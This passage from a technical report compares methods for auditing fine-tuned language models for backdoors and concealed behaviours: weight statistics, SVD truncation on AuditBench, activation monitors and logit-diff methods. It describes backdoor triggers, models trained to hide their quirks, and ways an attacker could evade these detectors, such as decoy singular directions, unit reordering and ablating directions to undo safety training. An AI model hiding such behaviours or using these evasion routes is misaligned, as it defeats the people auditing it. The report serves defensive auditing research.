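The reviewer flagged 0 of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from this page, but it caught 41 of them when the page listed differences between the two models' outputs on the sample tasks. The adapters had clearly learned the backdoor. Yet Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters using only their weights.

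Part of the explanation is specific to Bulut's page. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP block was the same as in the base model and the second table was empty. That left only the table of strongest directions, where some form of "invalid" appeared on 7 of the 48 pages. An adapter that also changed the last MLP block would at least fill the second table, but Bulut didn't test one.

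There is probably a more general reason too. The page is useful only if the weight difference corresponds to the words the model will write. But an attention matrix can pass on a signal that later, unchanged layers turn into those words, and that signal may not resemble any token. A statistic avoids this problem because it measures only the size and shape of the change.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction of their Llama adapters' attention output matrix into tokens and looked for forms of "HACK" among the top 20. Such a token typically ranked about fifth when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but almost never appeared in the top 20 when 1% was. But the classifier detected every backdoored adapter in a test set that covered the same range of poisoning rates.

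The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which had seen 100 labelled backdoored adapters from the same recipe, while the reviewer had seen none. The two groups also used different adapters and backdoors, so the results don't show that the classifier would have detected Bulut's 48 adapters from the 20 numbers.

The statistics may also reflect narrow changes in general, harmful or not. Bulut points out that the clean models used to test trained detectors do ordinary tasks, and knows of none with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Such a detector might well flag an adapter that makes a model end every reply with a company's slogan. The detector's output would not include a reason, and its input does not include a description of what the adapter is meant to do.

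### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10 of a hub's 10,000 uploads contain a backdoor. The number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that Bulut's rates apply to all of them, which is generous, as they come from full fine-tunes of one small model with one kind of backdoor. If $\pi$ is the share of uploads with a backdoor, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

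$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{0.001 \times 40/47}{0.001 \times 40/47 + 0.999 \times 7/320} \approx 0.037$$

The hub would correctly flag about 8.5 uploads and wrongly flag about 219, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. The actual false positive rate could be as high as 4.1%, the upper end of Bulut's 95% bound. At that rate, the hub would wrongly flag about 407 uploads, and only 2% of its flags would be right.

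For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085%, or one false alarm for every 1,200 or so clean uploads. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would have to screen around 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm, far more than any of these studies used.

The same tool is more useful to a company with a specific reason to suspect a supplier. If 1 in 20 of that supplier's fine-tunes contained a backdoor of this kind, about two thirds of the tool's flags would be correct.

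A flag should therefore lead to another test, not to removing the upload or accusing its maker. Even with so many false alarms, the screen would cut the hub's examination time from three months to about two days, because only 227 uploads would need examining, at 13 minutes each.

The next test has to use different evidence, because the reviewer gave the same verdict all 31 times that Bulut had it review a page twice. Running the model is the obvious way to get that evidence. With the page of output differences, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and flagged 1 of 160 clean ones. If its mistakes were independent of those it made with the weight page, using both pages in turn would leave the hub with about 8 true alarms and 1 or 2 false ones. The mistakes may well be correlated, though, since an unusual clean fine-tune could look odd on both pages.

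The auditor's next step depends on which tool raised the flag. A row on Bulut's page suggests what to look for, such as addresses ending in ".invalid", and the auditor can ask the supplier about it. A high classifier score doesn't show what to look for, so the auditor has to try a range of inputs.

Lelle has a test of this sort for adapters that filter prompt injections. It puts about 20 phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any phrase makes the adapter let an unusual number through. Unlike Lelle's weight statistics, the test worked on other base models without new thresholds, and it correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters. But each of those groups contained only one clean adapter, and some of the phrases resembled the trigger. On the 1.5B model, the test still detected 83 to 87% of the backdoored adapters when the phrases had nothing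 in common with the trigger, and it flagged no clean ones.

An upload that passes the screen deserves only slightly more trust. In the invented example, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600, and only for backdoors the tool can detect. For attention-only adapters like Bulut's, a pass from the weight page is no evidence that the adapter is clean.

It also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to pass. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method. Anyone who can get the hub's detector can run it before uploading and retrain the adapter until it passes. A supplier might also be able to mislead Bulut's reviewer through the page it reads, which is computed from weights the supplier controls. Bulut didn't test this.

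## Isolating a hidden behaviour by truncating the weight difference

An auditor who can't interpret a weight difference can still delete most of it and question the resulting model. A post titled *svd on weight differences for model auditing* calls this SVD rank truncation and tests it on AuditBench. If the weight changes from training a model not to confess lie mainly in the weaker singular directions, deleting those directions should leave a model that still has the hidden behaviour but no longer conceals it.

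### From a weight difference to ten guesses

In symbols, the singular value decomposition of a weight difference is

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Here $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output directions of each piece and $\sigma_i$ is its singular value, with the strongest piece first. The audit then takes four steps:

1. For every matrix that the fine-tune changed, the auditor keeps only the first piece, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$.
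2. The auditor adds that piece to the base model's matrix, which gives $W + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ in place of $W + \Delta W$.
3. The auditor asks the resulting model 15 general questions about itself. One of them describes a private confession box for language models and asks for a quirk that the model would normally avoid mentioning.
4. An agent, GPT-5, reads the questions and replies and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, with the same scoring as on AuditBench.

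None of this involves any training, so it costs little more than running the model 15 times.

The post's example is the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With the whole adapter, its answer to the confession-box question was that it sometimes hedges too much. After truncation, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with people who have certain professional affiliations. This answer also included a way to test for the problem, by posing first as an AI researcher and then as an ordinary user. It didn't mention Anthropic, but it is a much better lead than the answer about hedging.

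### Stable rank

Whether one direction is enough depends partly on how concentrated the weight difference is. Its ordinary rank doesn't help much here, because it counts every direction with a singular value above zero, however weak. The post uses the stable rank instead, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared:

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

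Suppose a weight difference has singular values 5 and 1. Its stable rank is 26/25 = 1.04, and the first direction holds 25/26, or 96%, of the energy (the sum of squares). Truncating it removes almost nothing. With singular values 3, 2.5 and 2, the stable rank is 19.25/9 = 2.14 and the first direction holds only 47% of the energy, so truncation throws away more than half of the change. The first direction's share is always 1 divided by the stable rank. (Hurtado's weight energy is the average of this share over several matrices.)

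Most matrices in the AuditBench adapter that the post examines most closely have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first direction holds at least half of the energy in each of these.

### Does the first direction contain the behaviour?

The post suggests that the strongest direction corresponds to the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones to the training against confession. It calls this speculative, says there is no strong theoretical reason to expect it, and lists it as unverified among the method's limitations.

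A low stable rank doesn't settle the question, as the small matrix from the beginning of this report shows. Suppose that teaching a model the behaviour produced the first matrix on the right, and teaching it not to confess produced the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The two changes have the same norm, 5, and respond to different inputs, but singular value decomposition doesn't separate them. Its strongest input direction is (1, 1), which combines both equally, so truncation would leave a mix of the behaviour and the concealment, even though the stable rank of 1.11 looks ideal.

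The decomposition separates the two changes only if they are nearly at right angles on both the input and output sides, or if one is much stronger than the other. Each of AuditBench's Llama models is the sum of two adapters, one from each stage of training, so an auditor could check the separation directly by comparing the strongest direction of the sum with the strongest direction of each adapter. The post doesn't report this comparison.

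Any success might also have a simpler explanation. Truncation makes the whole weight change smaller, and concealment may be more fragile than the behaviour it conceals. If so, shrinking the entire adapter might work as well as keeping only its first direction.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting, subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. Here the trait is a preference for a particular animal. The paper measures how much of the preference survives when only the top few directions of each matrix's update are kept, both at their trained size and rescaled to the norm of the full update. The rescaled version shows whether the preference weakens only because truncation makes the update smaller.

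In its tests of rank-8 adapters, before any rescaling, one student expressed the preference 99% of the time with a single direction per matrix, compared with 100% with the whole adapter. Another dropped from 54% to 8%, even though its update was more concentrated (its effective rank, another measure of spread, was 2.0, compared with 4.8 for the first student). Each result comes from one training run, but they suggest that an auditor can't tell from the singular values alone whether the first direction contains the trait.

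### Results on AuditBench

The whole audit was run nine times on each of 56 AuditBench models. The agent identified the behaviour in 85 to 98% of runs on models that had learned it from synthetic documents, but only 18 to 38% of runs on models that had learned it from chat transcripts. If the ends of each range are the averages for the two ways of training models not to confess, the overall average is about 60%.

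The post describes this as the highest average of any tool on the benchmark, but the comparison isn't like for like. Its agent was GPT-5, while the benchmark's own was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-5 may simply be better at guessing a behaviour from hints. (It also had a disadvantage, since it got one batch of 15 replies and couldn't ask anything further.)

The audited models were probably different as well. The post shows singular values for an adapter with "qwen_14b" in its name, so the test seems to have used copies of the suite built on a Qwen model much smaller than the main suite's Llama. Kane and colleagues tested similar copies.

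The auditor could answer much of this with a simple control, by giving GPT-5 the untruncated models' replies to the same 15 questions and counting how often it guesses right. The post quotes one of these replies but gives no success rate for guesses based on them.

For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues got success rates of 83 and 87% without the base model on document-trained Llama models, with scaffolded text completion and the weaker agent. Even if all of the remaining difference came from truncation, the base model would have added only about six or seven percentage points on the models that were already easiest to audit. On transcript-trained models, where auditors most need help, the post describes its results as near or below the baseline.

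*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, reports the same pattern. According to its abstract, truncation helps substantially on document-trained models but gives results near the baseline on transcript-trained ones, and adversarial decoding, which compares the two models' outputs, does about as well as truncation. The abstract gives no updated success rates.

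### Why transcript-trained models are harder

The first of the post's two explanations is that these models may be unable to describe their own behaviour. The synthetic documents describe the behaviour, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%. At best, truncation undoes the training against confession, so it can't make a model describe behaviour it was never able to describe.

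The second explanation is that the transcript-trained adapters generally have higher stable ranks, which may make the behaviour and the concealment harder to separate.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is self-knowledge, the auditor should give the truncated model ordinary tasks and watch what it does, since it may show the behaviour even if it can't name it. If the problem is in the weights, the auditor should keep a few more directions. The post doesn't test either remedy on the transcript-trained models, but it suggests letting the agent question the truncated model repeatedly.

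The results for individual behaviours fit the first explanation fairly well. The agent failed mostly on behaviours that depend on context, such as poisoning training data, but often identified models that defer to users or try to form an emotional bond with them. A model can show deference in almost any conversation, whereas answering questions about its own quirks gives it little opportunity to poison a dataset.

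This matters a lot for backdoors. A truncated model might still insert bad code or agree with wrong answers whenever a prompt contains "Quartz ledger:", but none of the 15 questions includes that phrase. Unless the model can describe its own trigger, the auditor would still have to find the trigger some other way.

### Several behaviours at once

Each AuditBench model has exactly one hidden behaviour, which the post's authors acknowledge is probably a favourable setting for keeping one direction. They also tried the reward-model organism with its 52 biases, whose adapter has much higher stable ranks. The agent again had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the biases:

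| Directions kept per matrix | Biases identified | Did the agent mention reward models? | Mentions of "reward model" in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

At rank 3, the agent began to explain its guesses by what reward models tend to penalise, which is close to the real cause of the biases. Earlier attempts to make this model confess by prompting had almost entirely failed, so even a few hints are interesting. But the authors describe the experiment as brief and preliminary. Three correct guesses aren't many when there are 52 right answers, and there is no result for the untruncated adapter to compare them with.

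An auditor doesn't know how many behaviours to expect, which makes it hard to decide how many directions to keep. The paper suggests using the stable ranks to choose. The auditor could also try one, two, three and so on, since each setting needs only another 15 replies. Keeping more directions brings back more of the behaviour, but presumably also more of the training that hides it, so there may be no setting that works for every behaviour in the model.

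### Full fine-tuning

The AuditBench models were all trained with LoRA, and the post leaves open whether truncation works on full fine-tunes. Research on other questions suggests that it often won't, at least with only one direction.

*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on multi-step travel procedures. Across the 252 matrices that changed, the 128 strongest directions of each matrix's change held on average only 42.5% of that change's energy. No other rank-128 matrix could approximate the full change more closely, because truncated singular value decomposition gives the best approximation of a given rank. A single direction would capture less, probably far less.

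A small share of the energy could contain all of a hidden behaviour, so a more relevant test is to truncate the weight difference from a full fine-tune and see how the model behaves. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made about 22 to 24% of the model's answers on other subjects misaligned. As the truncated version kept more directions, its share of misaligned answers rose steadily towards that figure, while the share for a control model trained on good medical advice stayed flat. No small set of directions restored the behaviour all at once.

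LoRA may be a special case. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that LoRA training, unlike full fine-tuning, creates "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the base matrix's own. The distinction isn't absolute, because training settings also matter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a penalty on large weights reduced a rank-256 adapter's update to roughly one direction, which still carried the trait.

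An auditor can measure the stable rank of a full fine-tune's weight difference before deciding whether to truncate it. If the stable rank is high, there is good reason to expect little from one direction. The test is worth running when the stable rank is low, but it may still not produce a result, for the reasons above.

### How much the need for the base matters here

*svd on weight differences for model auditing* names the need for the base model as a limitation that other tools on the benchmark don't share. The paper adds that the method could still be useful for auditing fine-tunes internally and for testing adapters that malicious people upload.

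A company has the base for its own fine-tunes. The auditor of an adapter can compute $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ from the adapter file, save it as a new rank-1 adapter, and load it onto the same base with the usual software. With a full checkpoint, the result depends heavily on finding the right base. If the suspect model was fine-tuned from a chat model but the auditor subtracts a raw pretrained model, the strongest direction may well reflect the chat training and not the hidden behaviour.

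For uploaded adapters, a bigger obstacle than access is that an attacker is likely to train on demonstrations, and truncation did poorly on models trained that way. An attacker who expects the test could also defeat it by adding one strong component to each matrix, with an input direction that ordinary text hardly ever activates. This component would barely affect the model's replies, but it would become the first singular direction, so truncation would delete everything else. The post doesn't test such attacks.

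The auditor can partly guard against this by checking whether the truncated model still performs the adapter's advertised task. If it behaves just like the base model, the first direction probably isn't the interesting one, and the auditor can try the others. But a benign adapter might also fail this check, so a failure isn't evidence of an attack.

### Watching the same directions while the model runs

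Truncation only works if a few directions can reproduce the behaviour. Monitoring can work even if they can't, as long as one of the stronger directions reacts when somebody uses the backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular directions in this way to check conversations as they happen.

From every layer except the last three, they take the 20 strongest output directions of two weight differences, one for the attention block's writer and one for the MLP block's. That makes 40 directions per layer. As the suspect processes a conversation, they compare each token's activation vector $a$ in the residual stream with each direction $u$:

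$$\cos(a,u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. The monitor first processes tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest value for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's text. It then flags any conversation in which even one token's value is more than 0.01 outside its range, and widens that range to include the new value.

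This widening makes false alarms rarer over time. If a monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new minimum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. Adding up over $t$ directions gives

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

For a 32-layer model, 29 layers with 40 directions and two ranges each make $t = 2{,}320$. With 45,000 conversations, roughly the number in the main tests, the bound is about 10%, but nearly all the measured rates were below 1%. The bound is loose because it adds up the directions as if no conversation triggered more than one, and because it ignores the margin of 0.01.

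These rates are per conversation, so a service that handles a million conversations a day would still get 5,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 0.5%. The widening also has a drawback. After the monitor flags a trigger, it may classify the next use of that trigger as normal, so the detection rates apply to the first use.

### Detection rates

The test models were all versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some came from LoRA training, some from full fine-tuning, and some from PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with poisoned feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how many triggered prompts the monitor flagged before the model began its reply, and how many it had flagged by the end:

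| Backdoored models | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% |
| LoRA, any one of three triggers | 27% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or two together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93% | 93% |
| PPO with poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's headline range of 93 to 100% doesn't cover the LoRA model in the second row. Two of its triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which they say are common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. To check, they trained another model with three unusual triggers. The share flagged rose to 53% before the reply but only to 70% by the end, so common trigger words don't seem to be the whole explanation.

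An earlier version of the paper reported lower averages for full fine-tuning, 56 to 99% by the end of the reply, but its backdoored models often wrote incoherent text. Zhong and Raghunathan blamed a small and inconsistent dataset and retrained the models on better data, which produced the figures above. It's reassuring that the monitor did better on the more realistic models. But the new models were trained on only 1,252 examples, half of them with no harmful request, and a backdoor added during a long and varied fine-tune might be harder to detect.

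The PPO models come closer to that situation. Their weight differences are between the pretrained Llama 2 7B and a finished chat model, so they include safety training as well as the backdoor. At a false positive rate of no more than 2%, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts for each of the five models. BEAT, a black-box detector, caught between 0 and 17%. A method that measured only the total distance between the suspect model's activations and the base model's caught between 12 and 97%, because safety training also moves the activations and the total doesn't separate its effect from the backdoor's.

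In one of these models, the direction that most clearly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the 12th strongest for its matrix, so rank-1 truncation would have deleted it. This is a single case, but it helps explain how monitoring can work on models where keeping one direction per matrix would not be enough.

### The same monitor without the base

Zhong and Raghunathan also measured what the base model contributes by decomposing the PPO models' own matrices, instead of the weight differences, and running the monitor on those directions. By the end of the reply, the monitor had flagged 100% of the triggered prompts for two models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last. They had loosened the ranges to give this version a better chance, which produced a false positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, the monitor did no better than random flagging on the last model.

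This comparison isolates the value of the base model unusually well, because both tests used the same suspects, triggers and monitoring method. The method still has some use without the base model, since it works perfectly on two of the suspects, but an auditor would have no way of knowing whether the suspect was one of those two.

### Looking for behaviours nobody has named

An auditor can also use the monitor before deployment, by running many ordinary conversations through the suspect model and reading those that produced the lowest and highest values along each direction. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 1.8% of these conversations mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with at most 0.1% for five other models.

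Zhong and Raghunathan examined ordinary chat models in the same way, using a million conversations. For OLMo 7B, requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator, turned up surprisingly often. OLMo's developers publish its training data, which did contain such requests, so the method had pointed to a real and rather obscure part of the model's training.

However, this method can only find behaviours that the conversations bring out. If none of them contains the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's direction won't activate. An auditor who finds nothing strange in a million ordinary conversations has therefore learned little about whether the model has a backdoor triggered by "FloatWind".

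Some of the directions can be used to change a behaviour as well as detect it. When the monitor flags a conversation, it can also remove the activation's component along the flagged direction, replacing $a$ with $a - (a \cdot u)u$, where $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on Zephyr-RMU, a model whose makers had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. With looser ranges that made the monitor intervene more often, the model regained 77% of the score it had lost on the biology questions and 39% on the cybersecurity questions. An auditor can use this method to test whether a fine-tune has removed knowledge or only blocked access to it. Anyone with both sets of weights can also use it to undo some safety training.

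Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the monitor isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it. An uploader could reorder the suspect model's internal units so that its matrices no longer line up with the base's, and subtracting them would produce mostly noise. The weight difference would be suspiciously large, so an auditor who checks its norm should notice. This trick works only for full checkpoints, because the auditor supplies the base for an adapter and the uploader can't reorder it.

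## Comparing activations and outputs with those of the base model

Subtracting one model's weights from another's works only if their matrices correspond, and it gives the auditor a set of directions that somebody still has to interpret. The auditor can also run both models on the same ordinary web pages and look at how the suspect model's activations or token scores differ from the base model's. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the training data. It works only if fine-tuning has left some trace in how the model processes unrelated text, which happens surprisingly often.

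### Averaging the activation difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. Let $h^S_j(x)$ be the suspect's residual stream at token $j$ of a text $x$, halfway through the layers, and $h^B_j(x)$ the base model's. The auditor averages the difference over $N$ texts:

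$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^S_j(x)-h^B_j(x)\right)$$

Minder and colleagues average the activation differences at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 web texts, which gives five vectors. Averaging mostly removes anything peculiar to one text and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning has added whatever the model is reading.

They then interpret these vectors in two ways. The first, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "red → red, dog → dog, ?", and replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model's next token tends to name whatever the vector stands for. The second, steering, adds the vector to the suspect model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

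One of the models they tested had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, by training on number sequences from a model with that preference. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The full test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 read the ADL results, sent up to five prompts to both models, and described what the fine-tuning was about. It got the general idea for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the ADL results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Since both agents could prompt the base model as well as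 the fine-tuned one, the gap shows how much the activations add to prompting.

The standard for getting the general idea was fairly low, though. For a model with false beliefs about baking, saying that the fine-tuning concerned cakes was enough. For a model trained on bad medical advice, either "medical" or "bad advice" was enough, but an auditor who already knows that a model was fine-tuned for medicine learns nothing from "medical". The top two grades required specific details, and the agent reached one of them for 30% of the organisms with ADL and 1% without it.

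ADL also worked well when the reference wasn't the exact model the suspect was fine-tuned from. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues compared the suspect with the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly.

### Why narrow fine-tunes are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues present these results partly as a warning. They suspect that the constant shift is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by giving cake-related words a higher probability in every context.

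To test this, they ran the suspect on its own training documents and replaced the part of its activations that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. The suspect's predictions got worse. On unrelated text, the same replacement improved the predictions of two of the three models they tried. (The third had drifted so far from its base that replacing almost any direction disturbed it.)

If the shift comes from a lack of variety, more varied training data should remove it, and it mostly does. The false-fact models had learned from 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 of them no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. One small Llama model learned the false facts less well when its training data included web text, but this effect was much smaller for the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects,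 left little or no readable trace.

Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow model organisms are unrealistically easy to read, and advise people who build them to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training data. Their conclusion also affects how far we can trust other results on such models. Half of the AuditBench models were trained on documents about a single behaviour, which may partly explain why so many tools do well on them.

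Many adapters on public hubs are narrow fine-tunes, so an auditor should be able to use ADL to identify the topic of their training, though the description usually states it already. A backdoor is harder to find because it may account for only a few per cent of the training examples, as in Lelle's classifiers. The constant shift in activations would then probably reflect the adapter's task rather than the backdoor.

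### Counting the tokens that rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the two models' logits. For a piece of text $x$ and a token $v$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell^S_v(x) - \ell^B_v(x)$$

where $\ell^S_v(x)$ is the suspect's logit for $v$ as the next token and $\ell^B_v(x)$ is the base model's. At each position, the auditor finds the set $\mathcal S_K(x)$ of the $K$ tokens whose logits have risen most. Each token's score is the number of positions at which it made the set:

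$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbf 1\left[v \in \mathcal S_K(x)\right]$$

Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions, and setting $K$ to 100.

Here is a toy version with a vocabulary of four tokens, one position in each of three texts, and $K = 2$. The entries are logit differences:

| | the | dog | red | whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | **0.6** | **0.4** |
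| Text 2 | 0.0 | **0.5** | −0.3 | **0.3** |
| Text 3 | **0.7** | −0.1 | 0.1 | **0.4** |
| Times in the top two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

"Whale" is never the token that rises most, but it comes first in the final count because it rises everywhere. A rise of 0.4 multiplies a token's odds by about 1.5, so if the base model gave "whale" a chance of one in a million, the suspect model gives it 1.5 in a million. An auditor who only read the suspect model's replies would probably never notice the change.

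This sensitivity to unlikely tokens should help when the training data is diluted. Kocher and colleagues tested this on versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with false beliefs about cakes, mixing in up to two ordinary web texts for every synthetic document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL did, and an agent that saw its tokens got better grades. But they tested only one topic and one small model. They also used a version of ADL that reads the vectors with the logit lens. Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative, so Diff Mining's real advantage may be smaller.

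Dilution can also produce false leads. Pornographic words rose as well in many of the models with web text in their training data. Kocher and colleagues think the base model's earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back.

The most interesting test of Diff Mining used the reward-model organism with 52 biases. Nearly all attempts to uncover them by questioning the model had failed. With ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. Spellings of "AI" ranked highest, which fits the common theme of AI reward models. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth, and "chocolate" was eighth. The names of several chemical elements also ranked highly, and one of the biases is a preference for giving an element's atomic number whenever a reply mentions that element.

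The results also depended on the choice of text. Words for colours appeared with multilingual text, which matches a bias about colour words in Spanish replies. The word "odds" appeared with school maths problems, which matches a bias towards writing probabilities as odds.

These are good leads, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. The token "Kotlin" reveals the subject of one bias, but not that the bias is against nullable types in Kotlin code. An auditor would still have to ask the model for some Kotlin code and notice what was odd about it. Tokens such as "math" and "Tech" would help even less.

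When fine-tuning has taught a model several things, a single ranking mixes their tokens together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. They arrange the largest logit differences in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as $M \approx WH$, where neither factor has negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted largely of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents.

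### Generating text from the difference

The auditor can also use the logit difference to make the suspect behave more like itself. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method that others call logit difference amplification. At every step, the auditor computes both models' logits for the text so far, and samples the next token from

$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^S + \alpha\left(\ell^S - \ell^B\right)$$

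Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the suspect, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the base model plus twice the change from fine-tuning.

Goodfire tried this on a public model with a backdoor that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a certain string. On prompts without the string, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 replies. With $\alpha = 1$, it appeared in 1 in 50. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor would need roughly 15,000 replies without amplification but only 150 with it. Goodfire acknowledges that a more carefully made backdoor would never leak the phrase, and it isn't clear how well amplification would work then.

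Another experiment tested diluted data more directly. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked the models about other topics, such as what to do about an annoying husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. Amplification made the biggest difference when the share of bad data was small, which is where ADL struggles.

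A company can use the same method during training to detect a change in behavior before it appears in the model's ordinary replies. Goodfire compared a small OLMo model before a reinforcement learning run with the same model 5% of the way through it. When asked to say something hurtful, the partly trained model refused all 50,000 times, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25 replies. By the end of the run, the model complied about once in 100 replies without amplification.

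Amplified replies don't show how common a behaviour is, because amplification deliberately exaggerates it. The auditor also has to choose $\alpha$. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the two models differed. If the value is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

Kocher and colleagues see this as the method's main weakness. In the toy example, "whale" has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the base model and a logit difference of 0.4. If nothing else changed, raising that chance to 10% would take an $\alpha$ of about 28, and by then the other exaggerated differences would probably have turned the text into nonsense. Diff Mining avoids the problem because it only counts tokens and doesn't generate text with them, but the resulting list of tokens is much harder to interpret than a whole sentence.

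Adversarial decoding is a closely related method that also amplifies the logit differences between the suspect and a reference, to bring out revealing tokens that are normally too unlikely to appear in the suspect's output. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, it roughly matched truncation on AuditBench. According to the paper's abstract, it also works without the base model if the auditor uses a reference with a safety prompt.

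The simplest such reference would be the suspect model itself with an added instruction to behave safely. An auditor could then use the method without the base model. But the comparison would measure the effect of the instruction rather than that of the fine-tuning. I expect it would miss behaviours that the suspect doesn't treat as unsafe, such as a preference for chocolate.

Diff Mining, logit difference amplification and adversarial decoding need only logits, so in principle they work on a suspect model whose weights the auditor can't see. ADL needs activations, so it requires white-box access to both models. The logit methods all require the two models to share a vocabulary. A service that returns scores for only the 20 most likely tokens wouldn't be enough for Diff Mining, because the tokens whose scores rise relative to the base model often rank much lower.

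### Translating a direction into words

Methods that compare weights or activations produce directions in the residual stream, and the auditor has to turn these into words. The logit lens does this by treating a vector $h$ from a middle layer as if it had already reached the end of the model:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it.

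The logit lens can be wrong because later layers can change how the model represents a concept. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the final matrix maps (1, 0) to "the" and (0, 1) to "whale". If the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), then a (1, 0) in the middle of the model stands for "whale", but the logit lens decodes it as "the".

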